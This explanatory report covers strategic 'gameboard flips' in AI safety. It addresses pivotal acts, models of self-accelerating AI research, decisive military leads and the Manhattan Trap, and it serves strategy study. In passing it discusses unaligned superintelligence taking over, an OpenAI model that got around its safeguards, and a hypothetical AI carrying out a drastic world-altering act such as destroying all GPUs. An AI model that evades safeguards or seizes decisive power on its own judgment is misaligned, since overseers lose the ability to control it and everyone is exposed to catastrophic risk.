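# The "gameboard flip" as a basis for planning in AI safety

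## What a gameboard flip is and how to recognise one

In AI safety, a gameboard flip is a sudden change in the strategic situation around advanced AI, deliberate or not, that is large enough to change the best strategy. The phrase evokes a board game in which somebody overturns the board instead of making the next move, so that what the players had worked out about the old position is of little use. Some strategists think humanity will survive the arrival of advanced AI only if such a flip occurs. Others think that planning on one is unrealistic, or that trying to cause one makes matters worse.

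Both groups want to prevent existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They mainly fear that companies could cause one by building superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) before anyone has solved alignment (the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend). Most safety researchers take the present strategic situation as given. Several companies are competing to build stronger systems, and the researchers try to make each system somewhat safer, for example with a better test for deception or a tighter security rule. This is incremental risk reduction, work that lowers the probability of catastrophe in small steps within the present situation.

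A planner with a fixed budget has to divide it between incremental work and work that helps only if the gameboard flips. Comparing the two requires estimating their leverage, which is how much one unit of effort lowers the probability of catastrophe if a particular scenario occurs. The planner also needs to know how likely a flip is, because work with high leverage can still be a poor use of the budget if its scenario almost never occurs. Estimating that likelihood requires first agreeing on what counts as a flip.

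### Where the phrase comes from

On 5 September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Richard Ngo, a researcher who was more hopeful about alignment, held a long debate on Discord. They began by discussing which AI systems would be hard to align. Yudkowsky replied that once artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match humans across the board) became possible, there would at best be a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors had it. After that, too many people would hold code that would destroy the world if somebody turned its intelligence up far enough. He said the first holders would therefore have to use their AGI to "flip the gameboard", because letting the game play out was suicidal. Yudkowsky also asked people who summarise the debate not to present any one reply as his main argument,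 so the passage is best read as what he told Ngo that day.

Yudkowsky calls such a feat a pivotal act, meaning an action that decisively settles a good outcome or drastically raises its probability. The term and the image of the board are both older than the debate. They appeared on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on alignment. The Arbital page originally defined a "pivotal" event as one that upsets the current gameboard, and it listed three ways to do so: settle a win or a loss, drastically change the probability of either, or change the conditions under which people later win or lose. Its list of pivotal events included bad ones, such as an unaligned AI taking over the universe, as well as good ones, such as preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences.

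On 16 November 2021 an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, rewrote the page so that "pivotal act" covered only good events. The editor objected that which pivotal act is easiest depends heavily on whether destroying the world counts, since destroying it looks much easier than saving it. Bad events are now called "existential catastrophes", and both kinds together "astronomically significant events". The edit also dropped the clause about changed conditions from the definition, although one of the page's examples still relies on it. That clause is the closest precedent for the sense of "gameboard flip" that a planner needs, because changed conditions make old plans obsolete.

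"Gameboard flip" is therefore a broader term than "pivotal act", because a flip may be bad and may be unintended. A deliberate flip is one that some actor plans and carries out. A pivotal act by the first holder of AGI would be deliberate, and so would a verified halt, which is an international agreement to stop or cap frontier AI development, with means of checking compliance. An intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI, could begin without anyone intending a flip, if companies let it run because they want better products. It might give one company or state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, including nuclear powers. Politics could also change drastically after a warning shot, a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that might move governments or developers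 to act. AI Impacts' *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* is an attempt to list unplanned developments like these. It starts from the observation that people tend to picture AGI arriving in a world like the present one, although almost everyone agrees that the world will be importantly different by then.

Whether a flip is good doesn't depend on whether somebody planned it. If a thief deliberately published the code of the first AGI, the result would be very bad, because Yudkowsky's window of three months to two years would close at once and every plan that relied on the restraint of a few holders would fail. The extreme case is the paperclip maximiser, Yudkowsky's standard example of a superintelligence with a worthless goal, which turns everything within reach into paperclips. Since that outcome leaves no strategy to choose, the bad flips that matter for planning are those that leave somebody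 able to respond.

### The guarded definition and the deck of cards

Yudkowsky treats "pivotal act" as a guarded term, one whose users expect pressure to stretch it and agree in advance to keep it narrow. The companion entry, *guarded definition*, gives an example from biology. Alice argues that consumer choice in supermarkets is natural selection, since shoppers are natural objects and they select their food, and that a programme on evolutionary biology should therefore fund her paper on shoppers. Bob and his colleagues respond by coining "ecologically natural selection" for cases such as birds breeding in the wild. If Alice then argues that the new term also covers supermarkets, she commits an extreme discourtesy. Some readers have fairly objected that nobody can create a rule of manners by announcing it, but the reason for wanting the rule still holds.

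Suppose a funder who worries about extinction offers grants for "AI safety". Researchers will be tempted to write papers they know they can finish, such as one on truck drivers who lose their jobs to robots. They can connect this to extinction by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries race each other to build AI. Even if every link is true, the work hardly changes the odds of extinction, because economic growth and goodwill between nations each depend on a great many other things. If such arguments are accepted, almost any respectable project qualifies, and the term no longer helps anyone choose between projects.

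A strict definition of "pivotal" still leaves room for unexpected candidates. Yudkowsky considers an AI confined so tightly that it can only output machine-checkable proofs of theorems chosen beforehand. The device could be called relevant, since mathematics is useful for alignment research, but he denies that it is pivotal because the basic rules of AI development would be the same with or without it. He adds that if someone came up with a clever use that did change those rules, MIRI would reclassify the device as a high-priority avenue of research.

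He illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards. The deck has a few aces, red for good superintelligences and black for bad ones, and the dealer deals until an ace turns up. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though nobody has won yet. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. A card that slows the dealer by 1% isn't pivotal either. A joker that permanently keeps all aces from appearing is astronomically significant, though not necessarily good.

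Yudkowsky sets no threshold within the wide range between one percentage point and eighty. Before the edit, the page listed borderline cases, including a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies. He also grants that nobody would need to reason about what is "pivotal" if people could put solid numbers on the effect of each intervention, but he thinks it unlikely that they can.

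### A four-part test

A planner needs a more definite test for judging a new event. The one below is this report's own, based on the Arbital examples, and is not established in the field.

1. Size: how far does the event move the probabilities of the good and the bad outcomes? The shift from 10% to 90% is the model case.
2. Speed: does the change arrive faster than people can revise their plans? In the deck it takes a single card.
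3. Reversal: how hard would it be to restore the old situation? The joker removes the aces for good. An event that merely delays AGI by five years passes only if somebody also has a plan that finishes within those five years. Otherwise the old game resumes where it stopped.
4. Strategy: does the best plan change?

The fourth question defines a gameboard flip, and the first three are included because people answer the fourth too quickly. More exactly, let P(plan, situation) be the probability of a good outcome if the planner follows a given plan in a given situation. An event changes the best strategy if the plan with the highest P before the event no longer has the highest P after it. Failing to notice the change lowers the probability of a good outcome by the difference, in the new situation, between P for the new best plan and P for the old one.

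Suppose Plan R puts hasty safety measures into the next generation of AI systems, and Plan S does slow foundational research. At first, R gives a 20% chance of a good outcome and S gives 5%. Then an event makes much more time available, and the chances become 30% for R and 70% for S. A planner who stays with R has better odds than before but gives up 40 percentage points by not switching to S. Now suppose that an event instead raises R from 10% to 90% and S from 5% to 60%. An act that caused this event would be pivotal by Yudkowsky's definition, but the event is not a flip for planning purposes, because R is still the better plan and the planner has no reason to do anything differently.

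*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes plans that do depend on circumstances. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work during a slow, controlled transition. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time. In Plan C, a leading company spends a head start of two to nine months on alignment before it hands work over to AI systems, perhaps in a makeshift way. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with hardly any institutional support and a limited share of the computing power. If the world moved from the circumstances of Plan D to those of Plan A within a few months, the answer to the fourth question would be obvious.

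The best worked example on the Arbital page involves uploading researchers. Someone has an AI that may not model human minds in detail but can build molecular machinery. They instruct it to make a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. The operators upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so each has about 27 years to think for every day that passes outside.

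Uploading the fifty researchers is a gameboard flip, with a reservation about how long it lasts. They might fail to solve alignment, so the uploads do not save the world by themselves, but Yudkowsky thinks that decades or centuries of unhurried work could plausibly be enough to decide between an AI that achieves nearly all possible value and one that achieves almost none. That is a judgement and not a calculation, but even a much more cautious one would leave a large shift. There is little doubt about the speed of the change, because the default was a world with no uploads at all. It is less clear how hard the change would be to reverse, since anyone with access could switch the machines off and rivals who copied the technique would erode the lead, though whatever the researchers had learned by then would remain. The strategy plainly changes. Before the upload, the fifty are racing everybody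 else at equal speed and have no time to check their work. Afterwards, the sensible plan is to protect the computers, keep other AI projects from finishing first, and wait.

In Yudkowsky's robotic cars example, a simultaneous malfunction makes large numbers of self-driving cars deliberately run over pedestrians, and humanity buries its dead and moves on. The event is fast enough to be a flip but not large enough, because the odds of a good or bad superintelligence stay about the same. The deaths are irreversible, but the third question is about the strategic situation, which returns to what it was once engineers have repaired or scrapped the cars. AI companies still compete, alignment is still unsolved, and whoever had the best plan before the crashes still has it a month later. The crashes might, however, serve as a warning shot and frighten governments into a halt. In that case the halt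 is the candidate for a flip, and it has to pass the test on its own.

### Is there a line to draw?

Some safety researchers would rather drop the term "pivotal act" than guard its meaning. They object that it divides possible actions into two groups where no natural boundary exists, and that people then go looking for heroic deeds in one of them. Complex systems mostly do not become safe through such deeds, and one critic has challenged others to name the pivotal acts of the past three billion years. A commando raid on the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but nuclear power stations owe most of their safety to layers of protection, at many possible points of failure, that keep one failure from setting off the next. On this view, the pressures towards safety could grow strong enough without any single event that looks important at the time.

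Defenders of the term reply that under a loose definition any useful work counts as decisive. A strategist can then collect a dozen plans that each help a little without ever asking whether together they would end the danger. Defenders also find the historical challenge weak, because AGI has no precedent and the rarity of heroes in the past does not affect how AGI behaves.

The critics are right about the continuum, but the best plan can change even when the odds move smoothly, and the arithmetic above shows when that change matters. If the prospects of Plan R and Plan S drift over several years until S overtakes R, the two plans are equally good at the crossing, so a planner who switches a few months late loses almost nothing. When change is this gradual, ordinary revision of plans is enough. The concept of a flip is useful when the situation jumps well past the crossing, so that the old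 plan is suddenly a bad one. Whether AI will bring such jumps is a question of fact. The charge of heroics applies only to deliberate flips, since one can also prepare for a flip without trying to cause it.

There are three main positions on flips in the debate. Yudkowsky holds that a flip is necessary because the current game ends in catastrophe. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) accepts that humanity has to change course but wants many institutions and states to bring the change about piece by piece, since a single laboratory that means to do it alone will frighten its rivals into desperate measures. (Yudkowsky answered that Critch's proposal seemed less alarming only because it was vague.) Piecemeal change might well be too slow to count as a flip, in which case Critch would have his safer world without one. The third position is that a flip is unlikely and that safety,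 if it comes, will come from an accumulation of modest measures. However, someone can favour modest measures without accepting that forecast. Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, recommends steps ranging from transparency and shared standards to international coordination. But in the lectures presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he also expects AI progress to become much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research.

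### News that is not a flip

The most common mistake is to call any large news event a flip, and there have been many such events in the last months of 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with the company's model Claude for about six weeks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. A day later, two organisations that maintain proof-checking software and its library of mathematics certified the formal proof, which is about 17 million lines long according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

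The old Arbital page listed "Proving the Riemann Hypothesis" as a non-pivotal event, alongside curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market. The proof passes the tests of speed and permanence, since a correct proof stays correct. It fails on size and strategy because the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted on the day of the announcement. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky described a hypothetical world where a theorem would be enough, because aliens have promised an aligned superintelligence to whoever gives them a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, another famous problem in number theory.

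An AI system's ability to produce this proof is evidence about what such systems will soon do elsewhere. Christiano makes this connection when he says that AI will automate AI research as it already has mathematics. After reading about the proof, a planner may rightly raise their estimate of the probability of an intelligence explosion, and may even move money because of it. The proof has changed what the planner knows about the gameboard, but the candidate for a flip is still the automation of research, if and when it comes.

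Political news can cause the same confusion. On 29 September six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title sounds like a treaty about superintelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" there means AI in general. The commitments are voluntary and the signatories can abandon them, so the accord does badly on reversal. It is also hard to name a safety project that was the best choice the day before the signing and a poor one the day after. Two months later Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. So far this is one company's proposal. If all the leading developers accepted such limits and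 outsiders could check them, the result would resemble a verified halt and might pass all four parts.

Someone who announces a gameboard flip should be able to list the plans they are now dropping. If they can't name any, that is a sign they are mistaken.

An event can change the best plan for one group without changing it for another. At the start of December, three US government bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) told readers to upgrade and put off a full account until the situation was clearer. The best plan for people who run a bank's network may have changed overnight. Whether it changed for someone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe depends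 on facts that were not yet public, such as whether the advances make it much easier to steal the leading AI models. If they do, every plan that relies on a developer's lead is in trouble; otherwise, the advances mean only a very large and expensive security upgrade.

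## Technical causes: self-accelerating AI research and a decisive lead

In the technical route to a gameboard flip that strategists discuss most, AI systems take over AI research and set off an intelligence explosion, and whichever company or state is ahead at that point extends its lead until it has a decisive strategic advantage. An intelligence explosion can happen without giving anyone a decisive advantage, for instance if several developers accelerate together. The two steps also call for different evidence. Researchers can partly measure how much AI speeds up AI research, but whether a lead is decisive depends as much on missiles and submarines as on software.

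### When AI research accelerates itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion might not follow even if AI did all the research. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever-growing research effort because researchers find the easy ideas first. An explosion requires AI systems' ability to find improvements to grow faster than the difficulty of finding them.

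Forecasters summarize this contest with a number, r. Software efficiency is how much AI capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power ("compute"). Each time the total research ever done on software efficiency doubles, efficiency doubles r times. If r is 2, doubling the research makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises by only 41%.

Suppose AI systems do all the research and compute doesn't limit it. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But each doubling also requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, because total research has to grow by that factor each time. Because research is also twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

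With r = 1.2 the factor is 0.89. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes about 3.6 and the third about 3.2, and an endless series of doublings would take 4 ÷ (1 − 0.891), or about 37 months. Infinite efficiency is impossible, so the model must break down before then, but efficiency could rise a great deal first. The first ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take 25 months. With r = 0.7 the factor is 1.35, and progress slows. The tenth doubling takes nearly five years, and all ten take almost eighteen years.

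### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe r under full automation yet, so researchers infer it from the past. When progress is steady, r is roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. In their central case, Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so r is 1, the borderline between speeding up and slowing down. They also list several other published estimates of software efficiency growth. The table below shows the r that each would imply if research input tripled every year.

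| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.37 | 3.3 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training at the largest scale | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.14 | 0.92 |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 | 0.70 |

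The published figures are therefore consistent with anything from a rapid fizzle to explosive growth. Research input is just as uncertain. Staff at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If software efficiency triples every year and a yearly doubling of staff accounts for all of that gain, r is 1.6. If the growth in chips accounts for all of it, r is 0.9.

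Two research organisations have studied the question in more depth. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduces new statistical methods for estimating these returns, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published a report on the same subject for Forethought in 2025. Both organisations consider an r above 1 possible, on mixed evidence. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, note that earlier estimates put substantial probability on values above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They also think that the data are weak and the models misspecified, and that experiments would be the best way forward. For example, an AI company could give its research teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest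 instead asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### The compute bottleneck

The main objection to the simple model is that automated researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for their thinking. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute for the final training runs of its models and most of the rest for experiments. If a company had a hundred times as many automated researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting to run experiments.

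The formula can account for this with a variable k, the number of times research input doubles when software efficiency doubles once. The simple model sets k at 1. More generally, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − k) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if r × k is above 1. If thinking and experiments contribute equally to research, doubling the thinking alone raises research input by 41%, so k is 0.5. In that case, with r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the one before, so progress slows down. For progress to accelerate, r would have to be above 2.

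How far k falls depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If AI researchers can make up for missing chips, for example by choosing experiments more cleverly or learning more from small ones, k stays high. If each idea needs its own large test, research input eventually stops growing, however many AI researchers the company runs. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to settle this in an earlier paper using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

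Another bottleneck is that some algorithmic advances help only in very large training runs, so a company with a fixed stock of chips might discover them and be unable to use them. AI may also speed up only some of the steps in building a model. Suppose two steps each take half of the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 55, a gain of 1.8 times, and no improvement to that step alone could more than double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on the part that AI can't yet improve. Phil Trammell, another co-author, argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that limits on how much work can be done in parallel could delay an explosion even after AI has automated research.

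Money can loosen some of these constraints. A company with better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, and it uses both to buy more chips. This feedback loop is slower than the one in software because it requires building chips, power supplies and data centres. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

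### Evidence from 2026

AI companies now report that AI has large effects on their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers merge about eight times as many lines of code per day as they did in 2024. The study also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. In July OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

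All of these figures describe activity inside AI companies, which is difficult to convert into a speed of progress. An engineer who merges eight times as much code isn't doing eight times as much research. Self-reports are also unreliable. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, put the effect of AI at 1.4 to 2 times. An influential 2025 METR study found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

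Cunningham and colleagues try to use such reports to test whether the feedback is strong enough. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Assuming that r is 1 and that the historical relation between compute and index scores holds, they calculate that progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

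The actual effect seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. If productivity has quadrupled since, which the economists consider very likely an overestimate, the gain is about 9% per point, which makes k in the formula about 0.56. With r = 1 and a fixed number of people and chips, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 1.35 times as long as the last, the same slowdown as in the example with r = 0.7. The companies have avoided this slowdown by continuing to add people and chips.

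The recent gain may already exceed the 15% threshold, because the 9% figure is an average over 16 points and the economists expect the effect to be growing. If productivity doubled over the last four points, the recent gain was about 19% per point. The threshold also depends on r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in the highest estimate, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, which is below even the average gain. But if the METR survey is closer to the truth and productivity has only doubled over all 16 points, the gain is about 4% per point and an explosion is still far off. Two of the co-authors, Whitfill and Cunningham, wrote in a research note for METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They added that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

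Forecasts vary partly because people forecast different events. In a METR study of August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could autonomously build its own successor. This could happen without progress accelerating at all if r × k is below 1, so Clark's higher figure is not a forecast of faster progress. Anthropic writes of full autonomy, "We are not there yet", and does not consider it inevitable.

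Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes the sceptical case well. It predicts momentous changes from AI within a few years, but a trend closer to linear than exponential, because more work is lost or repeated as a company puts more compute and AI agents on a problem. This amounts to forecasting a low k, which is compatible with the evidence from 2026. The safest reading is that AI now makes a substantial and growing contribution to AI research, but that this contribution was probably not enough on average to sustain an acceleration over the past two years. A planner can't infer from this that it won't be enough in 2027 or 2028.

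Companies can also slow the loop deliberately. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced an experimental rule that his company would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). If each doubling requires a new model, no doubling can then take less than 14 days, so the endless series of doublings no longer fits into 37 months. However, the rule binds only the company that adopts it, and growth could still be extremely fast, with ten doublings in 20 weeks.

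### From a lead to dominance

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the view that the first developer of superintelligence will dominate everyone else. On this view, once AI does the research, the gap between the leader and the others can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. The view's best-known advocate, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote in 2024 that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive", because a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

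In the simple model, a small lead grows into a large one only if research accelerates itself (r > 1). Suppose two developers have equal compute, one is three months behind the other, and neither learns anything from the other. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling that takes four months, the leader's software is about 4 times as efficient as the follower's when the leader completes its tenth doubling, and nearly 40 times as efficient after its twentieth. With r = 0.7, it is only about 3% more efficient after ten doublings, and with r = 1 the ratio never changes. Even when r is above 1, the leader has to keep its discoveries secret and the follower must not have many more chips.

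A fourfold advantage in efficiency corresponds to about 9 points on the Epoch index, a little over half the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. That is a large gap between two AI systems, but an AI benchmark can't show whether it is large enough to defeat a nuclear power.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out two conditions for a decisive military advantage. First, superintelligence would have to increase military capability extremely rapidly. If it improved weapons gradually, rivals could develop their own systems and keep up, or intervene before the leader's advantage became decisive. Second, the leader would have to be able to prevent nuclear retaliation, because a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities after losing a war can deter the enemy from starting one.

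Nuclear retaliation is hard to prevent because the defence has to be nearly perfect. Suppose a rival could launch 200 warheads after being attacked, and the attacker had a 99% chance of stopping each one. Two would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 200 would be only 13%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance of stopping each one. These figures assume that the warheads succeed or fail independently. A cyberattack on the rival's command system might disable all of them at once, which is why hacking features so prominently in these scenarios. But the attacker could not test the cyberattack on the real system beforehand, and would risk losing its own cities if it failed.

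Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could give its holder a decisive military advantage, "even against nuclear deterrents". He expects superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and sensors good enough to transform missile defence, with robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. None of this is known to be impossible, and planners who share his view of how far superintelligence will surpass human engineers should take it seriously.

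The argument is weakest on timing. Aschenbrenner says that a lead of months may be decisive, but also that militaries without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". Factories, drones and interceptors take time to build, even if a superintelligence designs them overnight. A rival six months behind will have superintelligence long before those years are over. It would then be the weaker of two powers with superintelligence, but to deter the leader it might need only enough AI to keep its submarines hidden and its command system working. For a lead of months to be decisive, either the gap between the two AI programmes must keep growing throughout, as in the example with r = 1.2, or the leader must strike early with something it can deploy quickly, such as a cyberattack.

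A decisive lead also depends on which capabilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues think that a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in narrow capabilities, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the results quickly. AI systems could become far better at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at running a shipyard. A narrow acceleration would help more with a cyberattack than with a missile shield. But Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power.

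### How long are the leads?

The relevant lead is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a rival reaching the same level. Writers on AI strategy mostly assume a figure for planning purposes rather than measuring it. For example, Greenblatt assumes two to nine months in his Plan C and one to three years in his Plan B.

Planners can roughly convert a gap in test scores into a lead in months. Anthropic's public models gained 16 points on the Epoch index between February 2025 and the summer of 2026, or roughly one point a month. At that pace, a one-point gap between the best models of two companies or two countries corresponds to a lag of about a month. The conversion works only for models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a better one that it has not released. It also stops working once progress accelerates, because models will then gain more points each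 month.

Leads of a few months are also easy to lose. According to Lotz, Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model until at least January to work on safety and security, and OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around its safeguards. Both companies acknowledge that slowing down hurts their competitive position. If a leader three months ahead waits 14 days after each new model and its rival doesn't wait, the leader loses 84 days, nearly its whole lead, over six models.

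Leads of this size look short compared with what a decisive advantage would require. A few months might conceivably be enough for a cyberattack that disabled a rival's entire nuclear arsenal, but not for building an industrial base for missile defence, unless AI sped up construction as drastically as research. A lead of one to three years would allow more, but in Greenblatt's plans it requires US government action, and a government programme on that scale would be hard to hide from states that had reason to fear it.

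### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI before China. People who want such a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and use them to derive three dangers that count against racing.

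The first danger is war. If a US project would end China's ability to deter an attack, China has reason to stop it by sabotage or a limited strike, and may prefer the risk of war to certain defeat. The United States could avoid such an attack only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves. The original assumptions include rivals who understand what superintelligence means, and a project that needs enormous data centres can hardly stay secret. Rivals who expect to win might hold back, but then the race is close and the United States can't count on winning it.

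Even a state that avoided war might lose control of its own system. An AI that could overpower the armed forces of China could presumably overpower those of the United States. A decisive advantage also requires a very rapid leap in capability, which leaves the least time for solving alignment. A superintelligence that obeyed its controllers would give them the same power over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so a democracy that won the race might cease to be a democracy.

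For these reasons Katzke and Futerman think that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather that neither raced, and races only because it expects the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If Katzke and Futerman are right, two governments that could each check whether the other was racing would both want to hold back.

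To avoid war, Aschenbrenner would have the United States pull clearly ahead and then offer China a deal. China would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise of non-interference in return for a ban on proliferation. He expects China to accept because it would know that it had lost. But the danger of war is greatest just before that point, when China can see defeat coming and can still act to prevent it. A promise of non-interference from a state that is about to become invincible is also worth little, since nobody could enforce it.

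The argument in The Manhattan Trap holds only if governments are well informed. Katzke and Futerman noted in 2024 that US policy aimed at a general technological advantage over China and had not yet turned into a race for superintelligence. A government that regards AI as one important industry among several would not risk a war over a rival's data centres, and the rival might then gain a decisive lead unopposed. The danger of war would be gone, but the other two dangers would remain. The paper also assumes that states are the ones racing, but companies can start an intelligence explosion before any government has decided what it wants.

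### Mistaking speed for a lead

Fast progress alone does not establish a decisive lead, though people often infer one from it. Even if AI now writes most of a company's code, that is not enough evidence that an intelligence explosion is near, since r × k may be below 1. The further claim that whoever reaches one first will control the world needs separate evidence about the size of the lead, whether rivals can copy the leader's methods, and nuclear weapons.

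To check whether an argument for a decisive lead confuses faster research with an advantage over rivals, we can suppose that every developer accelerates equally. If the argument stays the same, it is only about speed. For example, if AI research became five times as fast at three companies, one of them in China, all within six weeks of each other, progress would be astonishingly fast but no company would dominate.

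Acceleration might still be a gameboard flip even if nobody gains a decisive lead. If ten years of expected progress arrived in two, a safety project scheduled to finish in year five would be useless, and the planner would have to drop it. A planner should therefore treat the acceleration and the decisive lead as separate candidate flips, each with its own probability. The probability of a decisive lead through this route can't be higher than that of the acceleration it depends on.

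## Using advanced AI to end the danger in one act

Yudkowsky thinks a developer with a decisive lead would have to carry out a pivotal act quickly, because it would soon lose its lead and the world would not survive what came next. His reasons, which he gave in June 2022, amount to four claims.

1. Dangerous AI spreads quickly. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so two years after the first developer becomes able to destroy the world, about five others will be able to as well.
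2. Humans can't prevent this on their own. If every powerful company and state held back, weaker actors would still get there eventually, unless progress in both hardware and software came to a complete stop all over the world.
3. The first developer must therefore use its AI to prevent others from building dangerous systems, and must do so while it has few or no equals.
4. Nothing that would achieve this is weak enough to be safe.

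Yudkowsky argues that building a harmless AI is easy but doesn't remove the danger. He remarks that a sponge is very safe too, and that building one doesn't prevent another company from destroying the world six months later. People who want to keep building AI will resist anyone who tries to stop them, and the two sides are about equally capable. If unaided humans could win that contest, they could win it today. He thinks only an AI that can find and carry out plans beyond human ability would change the outcome, and such an AI could also kill everyone. Its developers would have to align it on the first attempt, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

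Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to go well. He thinks developers are not on course to align such a system, so for him the four claims mainly explain why humanity is in so much danger. His standard for success is also very low, since he would accept an AI that completed a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

### What the act might be

His best-known example is burning all GPUs, the chips companies use to train and run most AI. He calls the example unrealistic and says he doesn't advocate it, but uses it as a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would require. An AI that hunted down chips all over the world without hurting anyone would have to operate in a very complicated environment, and he thinks aligning it would be much harder than aligning one for the easiest act he can see. He chose a frightening example because he believes every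 act that would work is politically unthinkable at present.

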